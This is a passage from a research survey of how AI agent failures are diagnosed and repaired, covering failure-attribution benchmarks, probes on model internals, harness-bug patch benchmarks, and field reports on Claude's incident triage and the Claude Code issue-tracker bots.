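Guo and colleagues also found that some fields in the planted data could reveal the faulty step. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the step with the planted error was the only one that didn't match the system's own record of its instructions. In the DyLAN and MetaGPT runs, each turn was labeled as replayed or inserted. The researchers removed these fields before testing. A model that could read them might score well without diagnosing anything, so a result on Who&When Pro means little unless the testers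 removed them too.

### Information inside the model

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models compute more about a failure than their answers reveal. They used seven small models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model read a transcript, they recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes, at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

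score(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

*x* is the rescaled list of numbers for one step, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer. On the shorter transcripts, the probes found the right step in 37–48% of cases, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 11–24%, depending on the model. On the longer ones, the probes reached 18–29% and prompting 4–18%.

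The researchers also tried to get this information into the model's own answer, using a technique they call grafting. They looked for attention heads (the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on) that tended to focus on the faulty step. They took a vote among these heads and fed the winning step into other heads that shape the answer. Grafting identified the faulty step more accurately than the best prompt did for all seven models on both sets of transcripts. Accuracy in identifying the agent at fault sometimes fell, in one case from 64% to 32%.

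Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the faulty step than their answers show. But the comparison is uneven, because the probes learned from labeled Who&When transcripts and the prompted models saw no examples. A probe could have learned patterns in the labels, such as where in a run errors tend to occur. Chen and colleagues found that errors in Magentic-One are heavily concentrated in the early steps. Testing a baseline that uses only a step's position would show how much of the gap such patterns explain. The results also may not apply to large models, since the five large models that Zheng and colleagues prompted already matched or beat most of the small models' probes.

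### Whether there is one faulty step

All these scores assume that each transcript has one right answer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls step labels costly and often ambiguous, and the museum example shows the ambiguity. The answer is step 2 under the Who&When definition. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame the missed check. Their answer would be step 4, so a diagnosis that names either step would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

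TraceElephant's annotators first worked separately and agreed fairly well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the faulty agent and 0.64 for the faulty step. They then settled the uncertain cases together.

Agreement was much lower when experts could mark as many steps as they liked. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three hired experts each spent about 115 hours reading 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first and count starting by writing code as an error, while another accepts either. These figures probably exaggerate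 the disagreement about the single most important step, because the experts did not have to choose one.

The researchers ranked the steps in each transcript by how many experts had marked them. They ran each model three times to produce a similar ranking, and scored how closely the two rankings matched on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the shorter transcripts and 0.44 on the longer ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Combining one run each from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120B produced scores of 0.82 and 0.49, higher than three runs of Claude.

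The researchers go too far in concluding from this that earlier models did badly because the benchmarks were flawed, not because the models lacked the ability. A single label does penalize some reasonable answers, but DeFA nearly tripled GLM-5.2's all-at-once score on Who&When without changing the labels, so much of the problem was in the method. A score of 0.44 on the longer runs also leaves plenty of room for improvement.

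Sometimes no step in a failed run is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* collected 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because the agent's behavior had not caused the failure. A tool that must always name a step would have wrongly blamed an agent in all 12. The usual accuracy scores don't reward abstaining, so they don't discourage this error.

### From the right step to a repair

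Even with the correct answer to the museum example, "the Researcher, step 2", a developer would not know what to change. The tool that turned the web page into text may have scrambled the price table, in which case the tool needs fixing. If the table was clear and the model misread it, the developer might try a different model or a stricter check. Developers and users often disagree about whether the model or the harness is at fault, and they can't resolve that from a step number.

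The definition of a decisive error also concerns a single run, but a repair has to change what the system does in future runs. Replacing €12 with €18 at step 2 would have made this run succeed without helping the next user, who asks about a different museum.

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis and recovery on 270 real failures by agents that operate computers through the screen or act in simulated physical environments. It used some of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness did best overall, scoring 39 out of 100 for locating the source of the error (with partial credit for near misses), 36 for classifying it and 76 for supporting its claims with evidence from the transcript. A reader who checked its diagnoses only for fabrication would find little wrong with them, even though they often identified the wrong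 source. The evidence score may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.6 Sol also helped with the grading.

The researchers then gave five models the annotators' diagnosis and asked them to recover from the failure. When told only the location and type of the error, the models succeeded in 24.4% to 37.8% of cases, with an average of 30.9%. Adding the evidence and an explanation of how the error spread raised the average to 31.9%. This extra detail raised the success rate by 2.5 points when the fault could be confirmed only from an image, but lowered it slightly when the text was enough. Some of the successes may be due to the second try rather than the diagnosis.

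Diagnoses can still be useful without leading directly to a repair. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's output into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past transcripts into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. The gain is good evidence that the diagnoses contained something useful on average, but it does not show how many of the original failures the new instructions would have prevented.

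## Repairs to AI agents tested by running the code

A convincing diagnosis can still lead to a repair that doesn't work, so several research teams have had AI tools write patches for bugs in AI agents and then tested the patches by running the code. The results are direct evidence about AI failures, but they mostly concern bugs in the harness, and nearly all the models that wrote the patches date from 2025 or earlier.

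### How to test a repair

The most careful of these tests have six steps:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Someone writes a test that fails on the buggy code in the way the report describes.
2. **Check the test.** The same test has to pass on the version that the developers repaired.
3. **Rule out luck.** The researchers repeat both steps and discard any bug that gives inconsistent results, or they replace the model with scripted replies.
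4. **Ask for a patch.** The repair tool receives the report and the buggy code.
5. **Run the test on the patched code.** If it passes, the patch is plausible.
6. **Compare the patch with the developers' fix.** If the two do the same thing, the patch is correct.

Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBUG-SMITH*, give an example from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. A developer gives an agent standing instructions, called a system prompt. In issue 362, when a program asked the agent for an answer in a fixed format, the harness sent the model the conversation without these instructions. The faulty line was:

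```
events = self.model.structured_output(output_model, self.messages)
```

The developers added the missing item to the call:

```
system_prompt=self.system_prompt
```

The test records what reaches the model and fails if the system prompt is missing. Suppose a tool wrote a different, hypothetical patch that copies the system prompt when a program creates the agent and always sends that copy. The patch would pass a test that creates an agent and immediately asks for an answer, because the copy would still be current. But if a program changed the system prompt halfway through a conversation, the model would still receive the old one. The developers' fix sends the current system prompt every time.

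The developers' fix is an imperfect standard. An equally good repair that behaves slightly differently may count as wrong. The official fix may also only mitigate the problem. In Gemini-CLI issue 1484, which Chen and colleagues cite, developers added protection against infinite loops, which stops a loop without fixing its cause. If developers blame the model, there may be no patch to compare with. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that running tests does not show whether a patch is easy to maintain or fits the project's design.

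### The first benchmark of agent bugs

In *Can Agent Fix Agent Issues?*, Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AgentIssue-Bench from 201 issues in agent systems and spent about 500 hours reproducing 50 of them. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* (2025), most of the others could not be reproduced because model output varied between runs, outside services had changed, reports lacked details, or the old software would not install properly. The 50 reproduced bugs are therefore probably easier to diagnose than a typical agent failure.

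The researchers tested three repair tools, SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and Agentless, each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran every combination three times. In the published version, the share of issues correctly resolved ranged from 0.67% to 4.67%, or 1 to 7 correct patches in 150 attempts.

The earlier version had reported 3.33% to 12.67%, and the published abstract does not explain the change. The earlier version's detailed results still show how often patches that pass the tests can be wrong. Agentless with GPT-4o passed the tests on 18.67% of issues but fixed only 6.00% correctly, so about two-thirds of its passing patches were wrong. With SWE-agent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every passing patch was correct, but only 6.67% of issues had one.

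In the earlier version, the tools between them solved 15 of the 50 issues, including 8 of the 14 in general-purpose code such as logging and file handling. They solved only 2 of the 11 issues in how an agent operates its model, and 1 of the 8 involving memory. The researchers suggest that missing libraries and similar faults are easier because they often produce an explicit error message. Some of these successes probably disappeared in the revision, so the exact counts are unreliable.

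### Identifying and reproducing harness bugs

Cheng and colleagues, three of whom had worked on AgentIssue-Bench, then tried to automate the slow work of finding harness bugs on GitHub, building a working copy of the software and writing a test that reproduces each failure. Their system, AgentBug-Smith, uses language models for all three steps.

AgentBug-Smith begins with a triage task, in which GPT-4.1-mini decides whether an issue concerns the harness. With a plain prompt, the model correctly classified 46% of the issues in a hand-checked sample. With AgentBug-Smith's guided procedure, which includes a definition, a list of bug types and a set of yes-or-no questions, it correctly classified 92%. The guided procedure was also more consistent. Among the issues that each method labeled as harness bugs at least once in five runs, the plain prompt gave that label in all five runs for 72%, and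 the guided procedure did so for 92%.

These figures probably overstate how well the guided procedure would sort new reports. The procedure uses the developers' patch as well as the issue, and a new report has no patch yet. The sample also came from issues that a method had already identified as harness bugs, so it can't be used to measure how many such bugs the methods missed. Part of the gap may come from the definition, which excludes faults in areas such as logging. A model working without this rule would make mistakes even if it interpreted the reports correctly.

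The researchers then tried to reproduce 225 issues that the guided procedure had selected. They compared AgentBug-Smith with two systems designed for ordinary software.

| Model | AgentBug-Smith | SWE-Factory | SWE-bench-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45 (20.0%) | 21 (9.3%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 (20.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 (28.0%) | 31 (13.8%) | 1 (0.4%) |

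Even the best combination failed on 72% of the issues. Most failures happened while the system was setting up the software, for example because a library failed to install. Setup problems accounted for between 74% and 96% of AgentBug-Smith's failures, depending on the model. A team that already has its own product running would avoid many of these problems.

In another respect, the task was easier than real triage because the models could read the developers' patch while writing the test, so they knew what the fault was. Across the three models, AgentBug-Smith reproduced 75 different bugs. The researchers checked the tests by hand and judged 74 of them valid. A valid test reproduces the reported failure, but a wrong patch may still pass it.

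### Passing and correct patches for 200 bugs

Cheng and colleagues used AgentBug-Smith to build LIVE-HARNESS-BENCH, a benchmark of 200 harness bugs, some reported as recently as August 2026. About 31% of the bugs involve tools, and another 31% involve context and memory. They gave the bugs to three repair tools, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, and checked by hand whether each passing patch was equivalent to the developers' fix.

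| Repair tool | Passing patches | Correct patches | Right file | Right function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 39 (19.5%) | 18 (9.0%) | 75% | 69% |
| OpenHands | 35 (17.5%) | 17 (8.5%) | 81% | 66% |
| AutoCodeRover | 12 (6.0%) | 7 (3.5%) | 37% | 32% |

Of the mini-SWE-agent patches that passed the test, 21 were wrong and 18 were correct, and a team that relied on the test alone would have accepted them all. The three tools together solved only 24 different bugs, so running all of them and choosing the best patch would not have helped much.

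The two better tools usually edited the right file and often the right function, but seldom made the right change, so the share of bugs a tool locates is a poor estimate of the share it can repair. With failures in transcripts, by contrast, models often could not find the faulty step. The repairs may be difficult partly because of their size. The developers' fixes changed a median of three files and about 100 lines.

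The benchmark also leaves out many of the hardest agent failures. AgentBug-Smith's tests can replace the model and network services with scripted replies, which makes results repeatable. This works well for a bug such as the missing system prompt, but much less well for a failure that depends on how a real model interprets a long conversation. The benchmark omits issues without a merged code change, which excludes many cases where users and developers disagree about whether the harness or the model is at fault.

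### Comparison with ordinary software bugs

Cheng and colleagues compare their best result, 9.0%, with 40.67% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 ordinary Python issues that professional developers have checked. The 40.67% appears to be mislabeled and to come from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 issues. It equals 122 out of 300, but no whole number out of 500 gives that percentage. The project page for *Agentless* (2024) lists almost the same score, 40.7%, for Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same tool and model scored 50.8% on Verified.

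If that is where the figure comes from, the two results differ in tool, model, kind of bug and grading. SWE-bench counts a patch as successful if it passes the tests, so the comparable figure for harness bugs is 19.5%, not 9.0%.

The AgentIssue-Bench results allow a fairer comparison. In the earlier version of that paper, Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 12.67% of agent issues. The same tool and model passed on 40.7% of SWE-bench Lite issues, about three times the rate. Weak tests in the agent benchmark are unlikely to explain this gap, because weak tests would let more patches pass. SWE-bench's own tests also miss some wrong patches.

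The choice of bugs may explain some of it. The developers' fixes in AgentIssue-Bench changed an average of 3.6 files. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three repair tools with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49–53% of SWE-bench Verified overall, but only 13–20% of the issues that would take a person at least an hour. The tools also did worse when a fix involved several files. Agent bugs seem harder for these tools, but a good test would compare them with ordinary bugs that need repairs of similar size.

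A better comparison would also use the same model for both. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard lists scores for models run with mini-SWE-agent on the Verified issues. GPT-4.1-mini's score there would be a much better comparison for the 19.5%, but Cheng and colleagues do not use it.

Repair rates depend heavily on the model. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests repairs to Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software. GPT-4.1, the larger relative of GPT-4.1-mini, solved only about a quarter as many bugs as recent leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 67.9% on Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard for the same benchmark. The 9.0% on harness bugs is therefore not a good estimate for the best current models. There are no known published results for newer models on LIVE-HARNESS-BENCH, and the BC-Bench ratio can't be used to estimate them because BC-Bench's bugs are in ordinary software written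 in a different programming language.

### Written guidance from past fixes

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether lessons from past bugs could improve repairs. They divided the 200 bugs into 121 for learning and 79 for testing, with no project appearing in both groups. Starting with no guidance, mini-SWE-agent tried to repair the bugs in the learning group. When it failed, the system looked for a general pattern, such as an empty reply that the harness did not handle or an item missing from a function call. It then wrote a short instruction on how to recognize the pattern and what small change to make. The instructions could not include project names, file paths, issue numbers or text from the developers' patches.

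The researchers then froze the guidance and tried it on the 79 bugs from unseen projects.

| Set-up | Passing patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 28 (35.4%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| With guidance | 33 (41.8%) | 6 (7.6%) |

One of the five new successes was a fix for the missing system prompt. Without guidance, the agent usually made an irrelevant change to caching code or a formatter, or produced no patch. With the guidance, it recognized the pattern of a missing item and wrote the same change as the developers. All five successes were one-line changes, so there is no sign yet that this guidance helps with larger repairs.

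The guidance did not reduce the number of misleading patches. In each set-up, 27 patches passed the tests but were wrong. The gain is also small enough that it could be due to chance. If the guidance made no difference, a split of five bugs to none in either direction would happen about 6% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the baseline does not fit the main results. On all 200 bugs, mini-SWE-agent had 39 passing patches and 18 correct ones. Subtracting the baseline results for the 79 test bugs would leave 11 passing patches and 17 correct ones for the other 121, which is impossible because every correct patch has to pass. The two experiments must have used different runs or different grading. The paper describes manual checking for the main results, but says that an "AI judge" marked the system-prompt patch correct. At its overall rate of 9.0%, the agent would have solved about seven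 of the 79 bugs without guidance, one more than it solved with guidance. The rise from 1.3% to 7.6% is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the test with a consistent baseline.

SelfHeal, the repair system built by Islam and colleagues, gives similar guidance to newer models. The researchers had GPT-5 mini summarize past fixes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and combine the summaries into rules for 23 kinds of fix. One agent uses these rules and a web search to propose a repair. A second agent, the critic, reviews the proposal and can ask for changes.

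SelfHeal was tested on 37 bugs in programs built with the LangChain or LlamaIndex frameworks. All 37 produced wrong output without crashing, so this is a rare test of repairs to silent errors. The table gives the number repaired.

| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| SWE-agent | 14 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SelfHeal | 20 | 22 | 21 |

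The rules seem to have made a real difference. With Gemini 3 Pro, SelfHeal repaired 22 bugs with all its parts, 15 without the rules and 17 without web search. The researchers wrote the rules without using the test bugs, but those bugs came from public posts, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The web search could also have found the same answers on other sites, because it blocked only the site where each bug had appeared.

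The critic also had an unfair advantage, because it could see the test code and might have passed hints to the repairing agent in its comments. This can explain only a small part of the result, since SelfHeal still repaired 19 bugs without the critic, compared with 13 for Gemini alone.

The success rate of about 59% is much higher than on LIVE-HARNESS-BENCH, but the tasks were much easier. Each program was a single file with a human-checked, one-sentence description of what the user wanted. SelfHeal did not run any code while working on a repair. The researchers validated repairs with test files and describe no separate comparison to catch patches that passed the tests but were wrong.

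One post in their collection describes a misleading symptom. An agent could not answer "What's my name?" after the user had given it, which looked like a memory failure. When the user asked "Do you know my name?", the agent answered correctly. The name was in memory, and the problem was how the model interpreted the first question, so replacing the memory component would not have fixed it.

### Recommendations from an agent's own runs

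IBM's AgentFixer bases its recommendations on an agent's failed runs, not on a library of past repairs. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen checks on an agent's prompts, inputs and outputs. Some are simple rules, such as checking whether Python code has valid syntax. The others use a language model to judge the material, explain any problem and recommend three corrections. Two more tools look for root causes.

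The researchers applied these tools to CUGA, an IBM agent system, as it worked on 24 tasks from the AppWorld benchmark. They report detection rates of 64–88%. Many of the problems did not cause a failure, however, because the models often corrected or worked around small deviations. A developer who treated every warning as a cause of failure would waste a lot of time.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4o diagnosed failed runs with and without seeing a successful run of the same task by a different model. The researchers read both diagnoses for each of 26 pairs of runs. They preferred the diagnosis that used the successful run in 12 cases and rated the two about equal in the other 14.

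One task was to find out how many days remained on a Spotify subscription, rounded to the nearest number. From the failed run alone, GPT-4o reported that the final agent had not produced a valid answer, which would be true of many failed runs and would not help a developer. When it also had a successful run for comparison, it found a specific fault to fix: the code had rounded the number incorrectly. The experiment did not measure how many diagnoses were right, since two equally poor ones would also count as a tie. Developers also will not always have a successful run to compare.

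Mulian and colleagues then revised CUGA's prompts to address the kinds of failure found on AppWorld, and tested the new prompts on 204 tasks from a different benchmark, WebArena. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. Average success per attempt rose by only 3 or 4 points. For Mistral, the paper's task counts (eight improved, two got worse) also suggest a net gain of about 3 percentage points in tasks solved, not 7.

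Testing on a different benchmark is a strength, because the original failures were not among the test tasks. But the researchers wrote the new prompts themselves, included some examples specific to web tasks and compared several versions on the same 204 tasks. They did not test individual recommendations or compare the results with prompts that people had improved without AgentFixer. The revised prompts worked somewhat better, but the results do not show how much of the gain came from the automated advice.

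HarnessFix automates the repair as well. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it improved the original harness in every combination of four benchmarks and five models, by 11.1% on average. With GPT-5 mini, it scored 2.6% to 5.0% higher than Meta-Harness, the strongest rival among automatic methods for changing harnesses. These results are more consistent than AgentFixer's, but an average gain does not show how many of the diagnoses were right, since one useful change could make up for several useless ones.

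## Field reports from teams that use AI triage

The repair tests used bugs that researchers had selected and reproduced. Field reports come from teams that use AI triage in their daily work, sometimes on AI products, and can describe problems that appear only after months of use. But they are less controlled than the tests, and the teams chose which incidents to describe. Most of the reports below also come from companies that sell AI tools or services.

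### Claude's record on its own outages

Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models available to users, gave the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at QCon London, a software conference, on 17 March 2026. Since about January, Palcuie had been asking Claude about outages before opening the monitoring dashboards. However, Palcuie says Claude does not now fix Anthropic's incidents, and points out that the team is still hiring.

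Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at collecting evidence but much less reliable at interpreting it. In an interview for QCon London, Palcuie said that a model sometimes finds a problem faster than a person can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior".

The best example of collecting evidence comes from New Year's Eve 2025, when some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal server errors. Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate. It already had a file describing how a request moves through Anthropic's systems and another explaining the company's data warehouse. It then worked through these steps:

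1. It searched the last hour of errors and found a crash in the code that processes images.
2. It found that this code had been running for weeks without causing trouble.
3. It opened several of the failing requests and saw that the crash occurred when a request had exactly 22 images.
4. It looked up the senders and found about 200 accounts, all of which had started sending such requests that night.
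5. It checked when the accounts had signed up. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 with the same email template, created at a rate of nine a minute. The other 3,800 had never sent a request.

Claude concluded that this was fraud and advised Palcuie to stop looking at the errors. Without that advice, Palcuie would have reported a bug to the API team instead of calling in the account abuse specialists. The talk does not give the specialists' findings, but the pattern is hard to explain without fraud. However, Claude's advice covered only the fraud. The fraudulent accounts triggered the crash, but the faulty image code that Claude had also found would have crashed for an honest customer who sent 22 images.

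The second success involved Rust panics, which are crashes that occur when a Rust program reaches a state it cannot handle. A colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training used Claude Code to examine the logs. Claude Code found the file, the line and the failed check before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the logs. When asked for more detail, it counted the panics over time, showed that they occurred on two hardware platforms, and traced them all to one group of servers and a duplicate ID. It then began checking whether a new version of the software had been deployed just before.

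Palcuie first describes this as finding the root cause, then says that Claude was not yet reasoning about the cause. The second description is more accurate, because the failed check showed where the program had detected a duplicate ID but not what had created the duplicate.

### The cache mistaken for a capacity problem

Claude did much worse on a common type of outage at Anthropic that involves the key-value cache, which saves a model from repeating work.

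A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which do not change afterwards, so the server can store them in a cache. The server first processes the whole prompt at once to fill the cache (prefill). It then generates the reply token by token (decoding), reading the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. The cache can take up gigabytes, and Palcuie describes it as fragile.

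Suppose a conversation has 50,000 tokens and the user adds a 200-token message. If the server still has the cache, it processes only the 200 new tokens. Otherwise it processes all 50,200, about 250 times as many. When many conversations lose their caches at once, server load rises sharply even though no more people are using Claude.

On Palcuie's graphs of these outages, requests roughly double just as the errors appear, and then both fall together. These requests appear in the published transcript as "filter requests", probably a mishearing of "prefill requests". Prefill requests would explain the doubling, because each lost cache requires another prefill.

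Every time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it answered that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem and that Anthropic should add servers. This diagnosis was wrong because the lost cache had caused both the extra requests and the errors. More servers might absorb some of the extra work, but they would not stop the cache from failing. A separate count of new messages from users would have helped to distinguish a cache failure from a rise in demand.

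Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Palcuie can add a note to CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of standing instructions, to cover this one situation, but expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". Palcuie also worries that a new team member would believe the capacity explanation. Inexperience had helped with the Rust logs, because the colleague had no habit of reading them by hand, but recognizing a lost cache takes someone who has seen the outage before.

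The talk does not include an error rate. Palcuie chose memorable cases and did not count how often Claude was right about other causes. The talk also took place a month before Anthropic released Opus 4.7, so it does not cover that model or any newer one. Still, Palcuie works for Anthropic and has little commercial reason to exaggerate Claude's mistakes, so the report of repeated misdiagnosis is fairly credible.

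### Readable postmortems with weak causes

Palcuie also uses Claude to draft postmortems, written accounts of an incident and its causes. Claude receives the messages from the incident's Slack channel, a transcript of the video call and a template. The draft is readable and, by Palcuie's estimate, about 80% finished. But Claude tends to name a single cause, such as a code change, when the outage also depended on the company processes that let the change through.

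Claude also cannot use knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a team never tested its backup database. A reviewer who checked the draft against the Slack messages would not notice the omission, because the missing fact was never in them.

Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain in a postmortem draft. The postmortem does not become official until people have resolved every to-do. Palcuie also asks engineers not to share a draft before reviewing it, partly because Claude may later read it as a source. The to-do rule is useful, but it can flag only the doubts Claude expresses. If Claude wrote up a cache outage as confidently as it had diagnosed one, the draft might contain no to-do where it was wrong.

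Two other uses seem safer. Given an incident's start time, Claude can list the software changes made around then. It tends to report a root cause when it has only found three candidates, but if a change is easy to reverse, an engineer can reverse it and see whether the errors stop. Claude also summarizes a shift's 200 to 400 messages in a paragraph with links for the next engineer on duty, which Palcuie calls probably the least complicated win. The summary doesn't have to explain anything, and the engineer can check it through the links.

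### The bots on the Claude Code tracker

Anthropic also uses Claude to sort public reports about Claude Code. *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, by GitHub user azkore (2026), reports that the project was receiving about 2,000 new issues a week in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 researched and wrote that analysis in answer to azkore's questions, so it is also an example of AI-generated triage. The analysis identifies six automated workflows, only two of which use a model.

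| Workflow | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate finder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Comments on a new issue with a list of possible duplicates |
| Duplicate closer | None | Closes the issue three days after that comment |
| Triage | Claude Opus 4.6 | Adds and removes labels, but does not comment |
| Sweep | None | Marks inactive issues as stale and closes labeled issues when their time runs out |
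| Lifecycle comment | None | Warns the reporter when an issue gets a label that can lead to closure |
| Lock | None | Prevents further comments seven days after closure |

Together, these workflows can close a report without any Anthropic employee reading it. This can happen in three main ways.

Anthropic uses Sonnet to identify reports that may be duplicates. A script then posts a comment with up to three possible matches and a notice that the issue will close in three days unless someone comments or gives the bot's comment a thumbs-down. If the reporter misses the notification, the issue can close even if it isn't a duplicate. GitHub's own duplicate check appears before the user files the report and lets them decide whether to file it.

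In the second, Opus labels the report. In Anthropic's published settings for the tracker, "invalid" means that the report does not appear to be about Claude Code, and reports with that label are closed after three days. Reports that need more information or steps to reproduce the problem get seven days. The three-day limit is risky because *TianoForge* found that detecting invalid reports was the hardest of its triage tasks.

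The third way needs no model. Anthropic's sweep script labels an issue as stale after 14 days without activity and closes it 14 days later. It skips issues with 10 or more upvotes and does not mark an issue as stale if someone is assigned to it.

A human comment posted after the label is supposed to stop the sweep from closing an issue. An earlier version of the script ignored such comments and closed active issues because of a programming mistake, not a model's misjudgment. Anthropic fixed the mistake and extended the protection for popular issues beyond feature requests.

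### How many reports the bots close

The article *Claude Code's 32K Issue Tracker Tells a Story Anthropic Probably Doesn't Love* (2026) states that bots marked 9,990 issues as duplicates, or 37.5% of all closures. It attributes the figure to an independent analysis whose details closely match azkore's. The counts azkore gives for 14 March are slightly higher. The percentages below are out of all 26,792 closed issues, and some issues have more than one label.

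| Label | Closed issues | Share | What leads to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 10,069 | 37.6% | Usually a model's suggestion, then a timer |
| Autoclose | 5,502 | 20.5% | A timer, after a bot applies the label |
| Stale | 3,147 | 11.7% | Timers only |
| Invalid | 918 | 3.4% | Usually a model's label, then a timer |
| Needs information or steps to reproduce | 26 | 0.1% | Usually a model's label, then a timer |

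So the 37.5% is roughly right as the share of closed issues with a duplicate label. It is less reliable as the share that bots closed, because azkore counted labels and did not check which account closed each issue. The bot asks reporters to close duplicates themselves, and some presumably do. The article makes a larger mistake in the other direction by suggesting that a person may have handled the remaining 51% of closures, which include the 5,502 issues labeled "autoclose". According to azkore's estimate, bots were responsible for 49% to 71% of all closures.

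*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) examined who closed issues, but only for reports about visual accessibility. About 87% of the Claude Code reports were closed. Automated accounts closed 73.8% of all the Claude Code reports, or roughly 85% of those that were closed. Maintainers took part in only 4.2% of the reports, and 11.3% of the closed ones had the status "completed".

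Inactivity timers probably explain most of these closures. The median time to closure by a bot was 29.4 days, close to the 28 days the two timers take and far longer than the three days for a suspected duplicate. The researchers also suggest inactivity as the cause, but they did not analyze the rules.

None of these figures is an error rate, because closing a report may be the right decision if it really is a duplicate. A high closure rate could mean that users report the same bugs many times. To measure errors, someone would have to check whether a random sample of closed reports were closed correctly. Anthropic has published the scripts but, as far as is known, no results from such a check.

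One group of bugs shows why this would be difficult. In 12 issues, users reported that Claude Code lost the names they had given to saved sessions, or that they could not reopen the sessions. One user traced the missing names to the part of the harness that lists saved sessions. It searched only the last 64 kilobytes of each file for a custom name, so after a few more exchanges the name was too far back to find. By mid-March, four of the 12 issues had been closed as duplicates and one as stale, but the bug remained. Some of the duplicate labels may well have been correct. But the symptoms varied, and another user had identified three separate causes for one symptom, so matching issues by description could also have hidden a different bug.

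azkore argues that the workflows can create a cycle. A bot closes and locks a report of an unfixed bug, the user files it again, and the duplicate finder matches the new report to the locked one. The argument is plausible from the workflow files, but the analysis gives no example of a report that went through the full cycle.

### A harness bug that looked like a worse model

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, not to the API or the systems that run the models:

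- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it changed what happened when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the models to keep their text short. In one evaluation, this lowered scores by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

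The second change is much like the invented compression bug. Claude kept working but no longer had the reasons for its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. A triager who saw only the symptoms might easily have blamed the model. Even Anthropic's engineers, who had the code and internal records, took more than a week to confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce.

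The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic later ran its Code Review tool on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. When given the other repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to the tool.

This evidence is direct, but it comes from one known bug. Anthropic does not report how many attempts each model had or how many false warnings Opus 4.7 produced, and Code Review is one of its own products. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the added context, because there is no result for Opus 4.7 without the extra repositories.

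### Reopened issues and confirmed duplicates

A few teams have published ways to check their triage agents' decisions. One team maintains Next.js, a framework for building websites, so its evidence concerns ordinary software. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes an agent that used GPT-5.6 Luna to investigate the project's whole backlog.

The team had previously used a workflow, introduced in January 2025, that marked issues as stale after two years without activity (later 18 months) and closed them after a grace period. Hernanz writes that this closed some reports the team should have kept, because a report's age does not show whether someone has fixed the bug. The Claude Code timers, which allow only 28 days, could cause the same mistake.

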